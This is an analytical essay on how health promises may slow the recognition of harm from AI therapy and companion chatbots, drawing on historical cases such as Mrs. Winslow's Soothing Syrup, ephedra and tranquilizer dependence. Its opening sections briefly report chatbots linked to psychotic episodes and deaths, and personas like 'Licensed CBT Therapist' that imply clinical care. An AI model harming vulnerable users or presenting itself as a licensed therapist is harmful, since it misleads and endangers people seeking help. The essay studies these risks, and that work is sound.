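# How a Therapeutic Framing Slows the Recognition of Harm from AI Mental Health and Companion Products

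## What is a therapeutic framing, and how is harm normally recognized?

A therapeutic framing presents a product as something that treats illness, relieves symptoms or supports health. Drug companies use this framing, as do makers of herbal teas and meditation apps. Over the past decade, software companies have applied it to chatbots, some of which offer exercises from psychotherapy while others promise a friend who is always available. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a survey in which one American adult in ten used AI chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in 25 for companionship. The briefing also lists harms that people have linked to chatbots, including psychotic episodes and several deaths, and warns that most of the evidence comes from short studies or from the companies themselves.

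Harmful products have come with health promises before, including tonics, soothing syrups, tranquilizers and e-cigarettes, and years passed between the early reports of harm and firm official action. The promises may have contributed to the delay, or dependence and other slow harms may take years to notice however a product is marketed. Telling these explanations apart requires definitions and a way to measure delay.

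### Three kinds of chatbot

Companies build and sell therapy chatbots, such as Woebot, Wysa and Ash, to provide mental health support or treatment. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, act as a friend, partner or character over time. Many people also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for emotional support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a bulletin from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

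Companion and therapy products can overlap. Character.AI is a companion product, yet one of its characters is named "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking treatment). *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) notes that this character has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats. Stanford HAI (2025), in a comment to the FDA written with scholars from two other universities, treats such personas as a separate category.

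A second difference, independent of the first, is how the program produces its replies. In a scripted program, developers write the replies in advance, and rules pick one according to what the user types. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, worked this way. Woebot, whose maker discontinued the app in 2025, used language software to interpret the user's message but still relied on rules to choose the response. A large language model (LLM) learns patterns from huge amounts of text and composes a new reply each time. It copes far better with whatever the user brings up, but its replies are harder to control. A clinician can read every line of a script before release, but nobody can read every reply an LLM might give. Some of an LLM's failures will therefore appear only in use, which makes systems for noticing harm after release more important.

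### Three forms of the promise

Imagine a chatbot called Tansy. Its maker could give it a therapeutic framing in any of these forms:

- An explicit medical claim names a condition and promises to act on it. "Tansy treats your depression in ten minutes a day."
- A wellness claim promises general well-being and names no disease. "Tansy helps you put down the day and feel like yourself again."
- A reduced-harm claim promises that the product is safer than what the user would otherwise use. "Don't take your worst nights to an ordinary chatbot. Tansy is the safer one to talk to."

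Small changes in wording can determine whether a claim counts as a wellness claim. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy document on low-risk products, a maker may claim that a product helps manage stress or boost self-esteem, but a claim that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder" falls outside the wellness category. The document also accepts a program that tracks sleep, work and exercise and that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The FDA's category is therefore somewhat wider than the plain definition of a wellness claim above, because it includes some claims that name a condition.

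A framing can also work by implication. The name "Licensed CBT Therapist" promises treatment without any advertisement at all.

### Borrowed trust and avoided review

A therapeutic framing might protect a product from scrutiny in two different ways, which need separate names because they lead to different predictions.

A product with a claimed medical purpose benefits from the trust that people place in medicine. Users may then believe that it gives real clinical care, or more of it than it does, a mistake that the literature calls therapeutic misconception. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (2023) argues that advertising a chatbot as a "therapeutic agent" encourages this mistake. Experts cited by GAO give a similar warning about purpose-built chatbots whose developers invoke therapeutic approaches. Both warnings rest on reasoning, and neither publication measures how much longer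 a trusting user takes to notice or report harm.

The other is avoided review, in which the maker disclaims a medical purpose that its advertising still implies, and the disclaimer keeps medical regulators away. Under its policy, the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with its device rules, including the duty to report adverse events. The policy adds that a product's place in the category does not establish that it is safe or effective, but few customers will read that caveat. A chatbot that talks with suicidal users may well not count as low-risk, and so may fall outside the policy. Even so, Stanford HAI says mental health chatbots sit in a "legal gray zone" that wellness marketing and disclaimers help to maintain. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* goes further and argues that many developers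 deliberately choose the wellness or companionship label to avoid classification as a device. Both documents argue for tighter oversight, and the developers' motive is harder to establish than the effect of their marketing and disclaimers.

A disclaimer probably does little to correct the user's expectations. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), a study of how people respond to chatbots' medical advice, disclaimers had only a modest and inconsistent association with participants' willingness to seek a second opinion. The participants were reacting to scenarios, so their behavior in real illness could differ. If the result carries over, a disclaimer can change how a regulator sees a product without much changing how far users trust it.

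A maker who claims that a product "treats depression" gains trust but invites FDA review. Labeling it "for entertainment only" avoids that review but gives up some of the trust. Only a product that looks medical to its users and non-medical to the FDA gets the protection of both trust and avoided review. An explicit medical claim could therefore shorten the delay in recognizing harm by bringing in people whose job is to look for it.

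Some evidence suggests that the promised benefit influences what experts look for. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, interviewed 24 experts in health technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, and analyzed more than 100 policy documents. When the experts thought of a chatbot as an over-the-counter drug, which guarantees relief of a specific condition, they put safety and effectiveness first. When they thought of it as a nutritional supplement, safety still mattered but was no longer a top priority. They worried less about whether the chatbot worked and more that people would overuse it or substitute it for proper care. The interviews show how experts reason when given an analogy, but they are not evidence that any regulator missed a harm because of one.

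### From an event to a restriction

Drug safety offers a well-documented model of how a harm travels from one person's experience to a change in the rules. Six things happen, ideally in this order:

1. An event. Something goes wrong for a user. The standard term is adverse event, which covers any unwanted health occurrence during use, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse *reaction*, as *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* explains, implies at least a reasonable possibility that it did.
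2. A report. The user or a health professional tells the manufacturer or the regulator, or a doctor publishes the case.
3. A pattern across reports. Someone notices that separate reports resemble each other. Specialists call this a signal: information that suggests a new and possibly causal link, and that is strong enough to justify checking. Regulators and companies look for signals routinely, but *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* adds academics, independent research organizations, patients and carers to the list of people who can find one.
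4. A causal study. Researchers in universities, companies or agencies test whether the product causes the harm, for example by comparing users with similar non-users.
5. Official acknowledgment. A regulator or public health body states that the product can cause the harm, perhaps by changing the official product information.
6. A restriction. A regulator, legislature or court limits how the product may be sold, designed or used, or takes it off the market.

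The process has to start after a product goes on sale because trials before approval miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* attributes these gaps to the trials' relatively small, selected groups of participants and limited follow-up. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, signal detection also begins with a broad search so that it can catch effects nobody predicted.

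Real cases often skip the fourth step. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013, and graded the best evidence available before each withdrawal. For 71% of the drugs, that evidence was case reports. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last group contains only 26 drugs. Individual reports also lead to milder action, and were the basis of 57% of the FDA's new regulatory actions on drugs in 2009, according to research cited in *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*. This reporting system has well-known weaknesses, since few people report and their reports are often incomplete.

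So a product outside the reporting system lacks the reports on which most action has been based. Chatbots are largely outside that system. For a collection of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025), contributors had to search academic databases, news media and technology journalism. They called the result "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored such harms systematically. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven academic frameworks for evaluating mental health chatbots, including their own, and found that none specifies systematic surveillance of adverse events.

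### Measuring the delay

Recognition lag is the time from the first credible report of a harm to its official acknowledgment, and then to a binding restriction. To measure it, one needs three dates for the same harm in the same country:

- *R*, the first credible report, meaning one from an identifiable source that describes a specific harm in people who used the product;
- *A*, the first statement by an official body that the product can cause that harm;
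- *B*, the first legally enforceable restriction in response to it.

The lag to acknowledgment is *A* − *R*, and the further lag to restriction is *B* − *A*. *B* can precede *A* when officials act before they explain themselves. If no restriction exists yet, we know only the minimum length of the lag to restriction.

Each of these dates can be disputed. In August 2026, for instance, the FDA opened a public consultation on medical devices that use generative AI and said they "may introduce unique risks" (FDA, 2026). It named no product or harm, so this should not count as acknowledgment. A compulsory warning label is harder to classify because it both acknowledges a harm and binds the seller, so anyone who dates a history should say how they counted it. The dates also depend on the country. Of the 462 drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, 179 left the market in only one country.

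Their data also give a baseline for how long it takes to recognize harm when everyone agrees that a product is a medicine. The table shows medians in years, with the range of the middle half of cases in parentheses.

| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
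| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The middle row comes closest to *B* − *R*, though withdrawal is the most severe restriction and milder ones may have come earlier. The sample also leaves out herbal and non-prescription products, as well as every harmful drug that stayed on sale. Still, openly medical products, subject to medical rules, typically took years to go from first report to withdrawal, and the delay was no shorter for drugs whose harms were reported sooner after launch. By this standard, a lag of three or four years for a chatbot would not be unusual.

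The top row matters because recognition lag is measured from the first report, *R*, and so excludes any delay before it. If users trust a product so much that none of them complains, the delay falls between launch and *R*, and a history that records only the lag won't show it.

### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

Borrowed trust and avoided review give the hypothesis two parts:

- Among products that do similar harm, those with a health promise have a longer recognition lag than those without one.
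- Among products that do similar harm, those that imply a health benefit while disclaiming a medical purpose have a longer recognition lag than those that regulators treat as medical.

Avoided review and borrowed trust need different comparisons. The drug baseline is relevant to avoided review because it shows how quickly harm is recognized inside the medical system. It cannot test borrowed trust, since all 462 drugs were medicines. That test requires harmful products that nobody sold as good for health. General-purpose chatbots are a natural candidate, because they run on similar technology and their makers mostly do not sell them as treatment. If harms from ChatGPT took as long to reach official notice as the same harms from therapy chatbots, that would suggest the therapeutic framing was not causing the delay. The test is imperfect, since people can use ChatGPT as a therapist even if it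 is not advertised as one.

The most serious rival explanation is the type of harm. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of 5.5 years from launch to the first report for heart damage, and 15 years for drug abuse. All of these medicines were sold to treat obesity, so their framing can hardly explain the gap. Dependence is also a problem with tonics, tranquilizers and e-cigarettes. Their histories would not support the hypothesis if other products that cause dependence, sold with no health promise, took just as long to draw official action.

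The causes of delay in each case also matter, because a product with a therapeutic framing can have a long delay for other reasons. Officials may have known about a harm but lacked the legal power to act, industry pressure may have held them back, or the science may have been hard. Direct evidence that the framing contributed to the delay would favor the hypothesis, such as a doctor who read withdrawal symptoms as the return of the illness, or a regulator who set a complaint aside because the product was "only wellness". If the records are good and contain no such evidence, that should lower one's confidence in the hypothesis.

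Finally, recognition of harm can be delayed only if there is harm. If large, careful studies found that users of therapy or companion chatbots, including those most at risk, fare no worse than similar people who don't use them, official silence would be the correct response to the evidence.

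## How did tonics and soothing syrups avoid scrutiny?

In the nineteenth century, Americans bought much of their medicine from druggists without seeing a doctor. People called these products patent medicines, but few had patents, because a patent would have required the maker to disclose the recipe. Makers instead trademarked the name and kept the contents secret. They sold some products as tonics for general strength and vigor, and others as treatments for specific diseases, from colic to cancer. Before 1906, no federal law required makers to test their products or list the ingredients.

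Calling a product a medicine could also keep it legal. Vanessa Burrows, a historian at the FDA, explains in the Regulations Rx podcast episode *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* that many states banned the sale of alcohol before the Civil War but often made exceptions for medical purposes. People in dry states, women especially, bought alcoholic patent medicines to drink at home. This is a simple case of avoided review, because alcohol that was illegal to sell in a saloon could be sold legally as a tonic. Many of these buyers knew they were getting alcohol, but mothers who bought soothing syrup generally did not know what was in it.

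### Morphine for teething babies

Jeremiah Curtis and Benjamin Perkins, druggists in Bangor, Maine, began selling Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup in 1845. The recipe supposedly came from Curtis's mother-in-law, a nurse. The syrup's main ingredients were morphine and alcohol, and by 1868 Curtis was reporting sales of more than 1.5 million bottles a year, according to the Wood Library-Museum of Anesthesiology's catalog entry, *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup*.

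*Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* (Bause, 2012) puts the syrup's original morphine content at 65 milligrams per fluid ounce. That agrees with a chemist's analysis cited by M'Nutt, a San Francisco physician, in *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* (1872). The directions allowed a six-month-old a teaspoonful, or roughly 8 milligrams of morphine, three or four times a day. M'Nutt equated a teaspoonful with twenty drops of laudanum, a solution of opium in alcohol, and wrote that no physician would dare give a child of that age more than three drops.

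The syrup did some of what its makers promised. Morphine relieves pain and, because it constipates, also reduces diarrhea. An 1856 advertisement claimed both effects and added that the syrup "gives tone and energy to the whole system", which would now be called a wellness claim. Another advertisement, quoted by Morris in *Opium*, called the product "perfectly harmless" and the sleep it brought natural. Pictures in the advertisements showed plump children with contented mothers. Burrows thinks they appealed to a sense of duty, since a good mother would not let her child suffer. For a factory worker, a bottle was also much cheaper than a doctor's visit and a lost day's wages.

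### Why so few deaths were traced to the syrup

Doctors were publishing cases of poisoning by 1868. That September, *Poisoning by Winslow's Soothing Syrup*, a short notice in a medical journal, relayed one case and the view of another journal's editors that the law should prohibit the syrup.

M'Nutt's account of a later case suggests why mothers were slower to see the danger. On a neighbor's recommendation, a mother gave her restless, constipated five-month-old two teaspoonfuls of the syrup on the first day, and the child slept heavily and would not nurse. Not suspecting the syrup, she gave three more on the second day and another on the third, then took the child to M'Nutt, who recognized morphine poisoning. When he asked about opium, she said the baby had taken nothing but soothing syrup. The child recovered.

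This is direct evidence that a therapeutic framing can hide a harm. The makers had promised sleep, so the main symptom of poisoning looked like a sign that the medicine was working. But the mother also did not know that the syrup contained morphine, and Burrows believes that mothers who knew would never have bought it. The secrecy might have misled her even without the reassuring advertisements.

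Other things hid the deaths too:

- Infants often died of other causes. According to the Bangor Daily News' *This baby killer drug was invented in Maine* (2019), people often blamed these deaths on teething and diarrhea, the very complaints for which parents had given the syrup.
- Children became dependent on it. Diarrhea and restlessness are symptoms of opioid withdrawal, so a child whose mother stopped the syrup could seem to fall ill again and to need more.
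- Carers kept quiet. William Taylor, a surgeon and politician whose 1891 speech appears in the State Library of Queensland's *The Baby Killer* (2016), complained that doctors had great difficulty getting a mother or nurse to admit that she had given such a medicine.
- Doctors left cases unpublished. In 1884 a Philadelphia physician, Hirsh, in *Notes on a Case of Poisoning from Mrs. Winslow’s Soothing Syrup*, described a toddler who nearly died after doses that followed the directions. Two colleagues then told him of cases in their own practices, and he was convinced that many more went unreported.

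An official who looked for deaths could find them quickly. *Death in Soothing Syrup*, an 1890 report, describes a Quebec coroner who investigated the death of an infant after a dose of an unnamed soothing syrup and learned that five other families had each lost a child the same way.

Advertising money probably also helped them avoid scrutiny. Burrows told Regulations Rx that newspapers depended heavily on patent medicine advertising. Some contracts released the advertiser from paying if the state passed a law against patent medicines, which gave publishers a reason to lobby against such laws. She thought it very likely that papers had also protected Mrs. Winslow's in their coverage, but said that proving this would take careful archival work.

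### Thousands of deaths?

No reliable count exists of the children killed by the syrup, though popular histories often put the number in the thousands. M'Nutt wrote in 1872 that the syrup must kill thousands, reasoning from sales. He multiplied a colleague's estimate for California by 75 to cover the whole country. The result, 15 million ounces a year, would have filled 7.5 million two-ounce bottles, five times the number Curtis had reported selling four years before.

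The modern figure of thousands of deaths is no better supported. The Museum of Health Care's *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* acknowledges that there is no statistic, then adds that thousands of children "are believed" to have died. Berger's *Cure-All Medication Caused Death in Thousands of Babies* states this as fact in its title, citing the museum's article. The museum also writes that a teaspoonful held enough morphine to kill the average child. That is hard to reconcile with decades of repeat customers, or with M'Nutt's patient, who survived six teaspoonfuls in two days (M'Nutt credited tolerance from earlier, smaller doses).

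Thousands of deaths are still quite plausible. If sales had stayed at 1.5 million bottles a year from 1868 to 1906, one death for every 10,000 bottles would have meant 5,700 deaths. But that rate is invented for illustration, and the true one could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### What the 1906 law required

Doctors knew the syrup was dangerous without a count of the deaths. Hirsh wrote in 1884 that the profession had never doubted the need to regulate patent medicines. He also thought it absurd that the law let a shopkeeper sell unlabeled poison as a patent medicine, while patients received official warnings that their doctor's prescription contained poison. Prescriptions therefore faced more scrutiny than patent medicines, even though both promised to treat illness.

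Public opinion shifted after journalists began writing about these remedies. In *Collier's* magazine in 1905 and 1906, Samuel Hopkins Adams published chemists' analyses of popular remedies, including soothing syrups, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in June 1906. The act prohibited interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded drugs. A drug counted as misbranded if its label was false or misleading, or omitted the quantity of any of eleven listed substances, among them alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine and chloroform.

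The act did not require makers to test a drug for safety or show that it worked, and it let them leave ingredients it did not list off the label. They could still put morphine in a product for babies as long as they declared it. According to an exhibition text from the US National Library of Medicine, the Harrison Act of 1914 later made it illegal to sell narcotic soothing syrups over the counter.

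Disclosure still seems to have had an effect. Burrows says that lawmakers hoped to embarrass manufacturers, and that the makers of Mrs. Winslow's cut the morphine sharply once they had to print it on the label. Bause gives 26 milligrams of morphine per ounce in 1911 and none in 1915. The best-known attack on the syrup came between those dates, in the American Medical Association's *Nostrums and quackery* (1911), a collection of articles from the association's journal. The book placed the syrup in a chapter called "Baby Killers" and, by Morris's account, described four deaths at normal doses.

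Shops sold the syrup until about 1930, but by Bause's dates it had contained no morphine for the last 15 years or so. Retellings often overlook this and present the 1930 date as proof of how long the danger lasted. Even without those years, recognition took 38 years from the 1868 report if the compulsory declaration of morphine counts as both acknowledgment and restriction, or 46 years if only the 1914 act counts as the restriction.

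### The right to promise a cure

The 1906 act prohibited labels that were "false or misleading in any particular", and officials assumed that this covered false promises of a cure. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it did not. Johnson sold tablets and liquids as a "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". Prosecutors alleged that the products were worthless and that he knew it.

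Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, held that the act covered only false statements about a drug's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. He noted that the section's specific examples of misbranding all concerned what a product was or where it came from. He also noted that Congress had left the initial finding of misbranding to the government's Bureau of Chemistry, which made sense for ingredients but hardly for medical effects. He thought Congress was unlikely to have set standards where opinions differed so widely.

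Three justices dissented. Charles Evans Hughes, who wrote for them, showed that Congress had considered wording limited to ingredients and then broadened it. He accepted that doctors disagreed about many treatments, but insisted that some curative claims were plainly false. He also listed makers who had already pleaded guilty under the government's reading. One had sold "Sure Thing Tonic", which supposedly restored "nerve energy" and renewed "vital force".

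After the ruling, the law did not cover false therapeutic claims on labels. Federal prosecutors could charge a maker who misstated a bottle's morphine content, but not one who falsely claimed that the product cured cancer.

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited false and fraudulent curative claims. In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court, in an opinion by Hughes, found the government's charges sufficient because they alleged that the claims were both false and made with intent to deceive. Because the amendment required fraud, a maker who sincerely believed in a useless remedy had a defense. The Bureau of Chemistry lost several cases over egregious products, although its seizures rose in the 1920s and 1930s.

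According to Burrows, the bureau did win a misbranding case against Mrs. Winslow's over the word "soothing" and other inflated promises, and the courts made the company remove every statement it could not conclusively demonstrate. The government attacked the syrup for its advertising, while the morphine had been lawful as long as the label declared it.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 a medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and doctors identified it as the cause within weeks. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history published by the FDA, describes what happened. Sulfanilamide was effective against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. To make a liquid version, the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance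 but not its toxicity, because the law didn't require toxicity testing.

The first shipments left in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa reported several deaths to the AMA, whose laboratory isolated the poison and issued a public warning. The FDA learned of the deaths on October 14 and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work on recovering the drug. They and local officials retrieved all but about six of the 240 gallons made. The FDA could legally seize it only because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol, so the agency could not have acted if Massengill had called it a "solution".

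A therapeutic framing is clearly not enough to cause a long delay in recognizing harm. The elixir was an openly medical product, and trusted family doctors often prescribed it, yet officials noticed it within about five weeks of the first shipments.

The pattern of harm explains much of the contrast. The elixir caused kidney failure, with severe pain and no urine, in people who had typically gone to the doctor with a sore throat. Six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of whom had doctors who could compare notes. The syrup's victims seemed to fall asleep. They died in ones and twos over decades, at an age when death was common, and most users survived. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference, since morphine can also kill within hours. By 1937 the AMA also had a laboratory ready to test a suspect drug, and the FDA had a field force to find it. Even then, some people hid what they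 knew. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that none of his five elixir patients had died, when four had.

The deaths broke a deadlock in Congress. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to prove scientifically that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. It also let the FDA act against false therapeutic claims without proving intent to defraud. In 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to prove that new drugs work.

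### From tonics to supplements

After these reforms, a maker who promised a cure was selling a drug and needed evidence, so the vaguer language of the old tonics became more attractive. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 allows makers of vitamins, herbs and similar products to use such language in structure/function claims, which describe how an ingredient affects the structure or working of the body. "Calcium builds strong bones" is one example, whereas "calcium treats osteoporosis" is a disease claim and would make the product a drug. The FDA's current policy on wellness devices makes a similar distinction.

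A supplement maker must have evidence that a structure/function claim is truthful and must notify the FDA within 30 days of first marketing the product with it, but does not need the agency's approval. The label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that "This product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease." The FDA must show that a supplement poses a significant or unreasonable risk before taking it off the market.

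Ephedra tested this arrangement. The herb contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises blood pressure and heart rate, and companies sold it for weight loss and energy. In December 1993, Texas health officials began receiving reports of harm, which eventually included heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The FDA proposed warnings and dose limits in June 1997, then withdrew most of the proposal in 2000 after the GAO criticized the evidence for the limits. The FDA's ban on ephedra supplements took effect in April 2004.

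The ban came a little over ten years after the Texas reports. Among medicines launched after 1960 in Onakpoya and colleagues' data, the median time from first report to withdrawal was three years. Ephedra is a single, notorious case, so the comparison cannot show that supplements are generally slower. The FDA had publicly described the danger by 1997 at the latest, nearly seven years before the ban. Consumers' trust in a natural product may have delayed some of the early reports, but it cannot account for the wait after the agency knew of the danger. The burden of proof that Congress had placed on the FDA is a better explanation, together with industry opposition and the poor quality of the reports. Congress did not require supplement makers to pass serious complaints to the agency until 2006.

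## Why was dependence on tranquilizers recognized so late?

Tranquilizers were prescription medicines, unlike ephedra, which went on sale without FDA approval, so almost every user had a doctor. Yet this supervision did not quickly expose their main harm, dependence. Researchers described withdrawal from Librium in 1961, but British doctors received no plain official warning about the risk at ordinary doses until 1988.

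People who took tranquilizers only as prescribed could still have withdrawal symptoms, a harm called normal-dose dependence. This can happen without addiction, which also involves craving and compulsive use. Doctors and officials were slow to recognize the harm partly because they were looking for addicts.

### From Miltown to Valium

In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors commonly treated anxiety and insomnia with barbiturates. People often abused these sedatives, which could kill at about ten times the usual dose, according to *Benzodiazepines I*, a review of the drugs that replaced them. In the mid-1950s Wallace Laboratories launched meprobamate (Miltown) as a safer alternative. It sold extremely well, but patients became physically dependent on it and had trouble stopping unless they tapered the dose. Shade, Ritvo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term neurological consequences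 following benzodiazepine exposure*, judge that it was not appreciably safer than barbiturates. Congress listed meprobamate as a controlled drug in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970.

By then doctors had moved on to the benzodiazepines. Roche introduced Librium (chlordiazepoxide) in 1960 and Valium (diazepam) in 1963. Pharmacies in England and Wales dispensed fewer than 5 million prescriptions for the three main brands in 1965 and 12.5 million in 1970, according to *'Under official and expert discussion'* (Schulze, 2016). British prescribing of benzodiazepines peaked at about 31 million prescriptions in 1979. The US government made the drugs controlled substances in 1975, which limited repeat prescriptions. Officials were mainly worried about abuse, so this restriction did not amount to recognizing dependence in patients who took the drugs as prescribed.

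The Australian addiction specialist Lennane (1986) pointed out in *Treatment of Benzodiazepine Dependence* that companies had launched every new sedative as "non-habit forming". With the benzodiazepines, they could also truthfully claim reduced harm, because an overdose was much less likely to kill than an overdose of barbiturates. This advantage seems to have distracted doctors from the risk of dependence. Shade and colleagues say it led the medical profession to overlook the first reports of dependence.

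Roche promoted the comparison heavily in Britain. In *Memorandum by Dr Reg Peart*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry, Peart says sales representatives made 1,000 visits a week and the campaign distributed more than 10,000 copies of a book on benzodiazepines by J. Marks, Roche's former director of clinical research. Peart ran a campaign group for people harmed by tranquilizers, and his figures are hard to check.

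Manufacturers advertised tranquilizers to doctors, often picturing the patients as housewives. A 1960s advertisement for Wyeth's benzodiazepine Serax showed a woman behind mops and brooms arranged like prison bars. Wyeth told doctors that they couldn't set her free but could make her less anxious. In the 1970s, feminists objected that unhappy housewives needed liberation rather than tranquilizers. They opposed treating unhappiness as an illness, and at first their criticism had little to do with withdrawal. But it drew attention to how long many patients stayed on the drugs, and according to Schulze, this concern eventually led researchers to examine dependence.

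### Eleven patients on very high doses

The first study of benzodiazepine withdrawal came within a year of Librium's launch. In *Withdrawal Reactions from Chlordiazepoxide ("Librium")*, Hollister, Motzenbecker and Degan (1961) describe giving 36 psychiatric patients at a veterans' hospital in California 100 to 600 milligrams a day, when the usual dose was 30 to 75. They then switched 11 of the patients, all on at least 300 milligrams, to a placebo without telling them, though the staff who recorded the symptoms knew about the switch.

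Ten of the 11 developed new symptoms. Six became depressed, five became agitated or could not sleep, and five had worsening psychosis. Two had seizures, on the seventh and eighth days.

Hollister and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that the patients' original illness had simply returned. Nearly all the patients got worse soon after the switch, as the drug disappeared from their blood. The seizures and the timing also pointed to withdrawal, since symptoms came on more slowly than after meprobamate, which the body clears about twice as fast. Other researchers had to establish much of this again twenty years later.

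A family doctor still had fairly good reasons to set the study aside. The doses were 8 to 20 times the usual ones, and 8 of the 11 patients had schizophrenia, for which Librium was not a standard treatment. The paper stated that habituation had not so far occurred at normal doses, and it advised only against stopping *large* doses abruptly. It was also reassuring about safety, because patients had taken these doses for months with few side effects, whereas ten times the normal dose of a barbiturate could be fatal.

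The slow onset of withdrawal probably also helped hide the problem. Most symptoms appeared between the fourth and eighth days, so a patient who stopped Librium might feel well for several days before getting worse, which looks much more like a returning illness than a reaction to stopping a drug. Meprobamate had a similar therapeutic framing, but its withdrawal was quicker and more acute, and doctors seem to have accepted within a few years that it caused dependence. The framing alone therefore doesn't explain why dependence on benzodiazepines took so long to recognize.

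More reports followed, including "Addiction to diazepam" in the *British Medical Journal* in 1967. Behan (2004), in *The Benzodiazepines*, cites a 1972 trial, sponsored by Wyeth, in which two of 30 patients had epileptic seizures while withdrawing from Ativan (lorazepam) after three weeks. Behan, a former Ativan patient who had sued the manufacturers, says that Wyeth left an appropriate warning out of its British data sheet, the official product information for doctors. King reports in *Is there still a role for benzodiazepines in general practice?* that the litigation had 14,000 claimants by March 1992. It collapsed after public legal funding ended, and no court ruled on what the companies had known.

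### Twenty-eight people or half a million?

Librium and Valium were on sale before Britain's Medicines Act of 1968. By Behan's account, they received "Licences of Right", which involved no assessment of safety or effectiveness. A government advisory body, the Committee on the Review of Medicines, later reviewed such drugs and published its findings on benzodiazepines in March 1980. It concluded that their true addiction potential was low, and cited an estimate that 28 people in the United Kingdom had been dependent on them between 1960 and 1977.

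In June 1986, a report in a bulletin on adverse drug reactions estimated that perhaps half a million people were dependent on tranquilizers. A health minister gave Parliament that figure in an answer recorded in Hansard.

The second figure is about 18,000 times the first, but the two measure different things. The 28 appear to be recorded cases of addiction in the traditional sense, where people seek out a drug and keep raising the dose. The government's definition certainly excluded most patients with withdrawal symptoms. In March 1980 a minister told Parliament that the tremor, nausea and insomnia that could follow abrupt discontinuation were "not considered indicative of dependence" (Hansard, 1980). By this reasoning, someone who took Valium exactly as directed and became ill on stopping was not dependent.

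The half million, by contrast, was an estimate of how many people were dependent, whether or not a doctor had identified them. King reports that Britain had between 800,000 and 1.6 million long-term users, and in an early trial 27% to 45% of patients had withdrawal symptoms. Multiplying these ranges gives roughly 220,000 to 720,000 people, so the estimate is reasonable.

There is also something wrong with the committee's arithmetic. It said that 28 people was equivalent to 5 to 10 cases per million patient-months, where a patient-month is one person taking the drug for one month. The total exposure this implies is easy to calculate:

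- At 10 cases per million, 28 cases imply 2.8 million patient-months.
- At 5 cases per million, they imply 5.6 million patient-months.

The total exposure implied by the committee's rate is supposed to cover the whole country for 18 years. Yet doctors in England alone wrote an estimated 25.2 million benzodiazepine prescriptions in 1978, according to figures given to Parliament (Hansard, 1980). If each prescription lasted a month, exposure in that year alone was at least four times the 18-year total. Even if each lasted only a week, it was about 5.8 million patient-months.

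Perhaps someone inverted the rate. One case per 5 to 10 *million patient-months* would imply a total of 140 to 280 million patient-months, which fits prescribing levels much better. The campaigner Haslam says in *The Iatrogenic Tranquilliser Scandal* that doctors in England and Wales issued more than 300 million prescriptions over the period. Marks had also published a rate of one case per 5 million patient-months. This is a guess, but if it is right, the corrected rate makes the drugs look far safer still. With a rate that low, people should have asked whether doctors were recognizing and recording the cases at all.

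The committee warned that abrupt withdrawal after high doses or long treatment could cause confusion and convulsions, and it recommended short courses and gradual withdrawal. It also doubted that the drugs still relieved anxiety after four months. But *The CRM on benzodiazepines* described the committee's guidelines as "not rigid recommendations", and they were meant to help manufacturers revise their licenses. Ministers said they had no plans to restrict the prescribing of Valium.

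### Withdrawal that looked like illness

Benzodiazepines relieve anxiety and insomnia, but withdrawal from them causes the same symptoms. Suppose a woman takes Valium for her nerves for a year, then stops. A week later she is shaking and cannot sleep. She and her doctor conclude that her illness has come back, he renews the prescription, and within a day or so she feels better. To both of them, her improvement looks like good evidence that she needs the drug.

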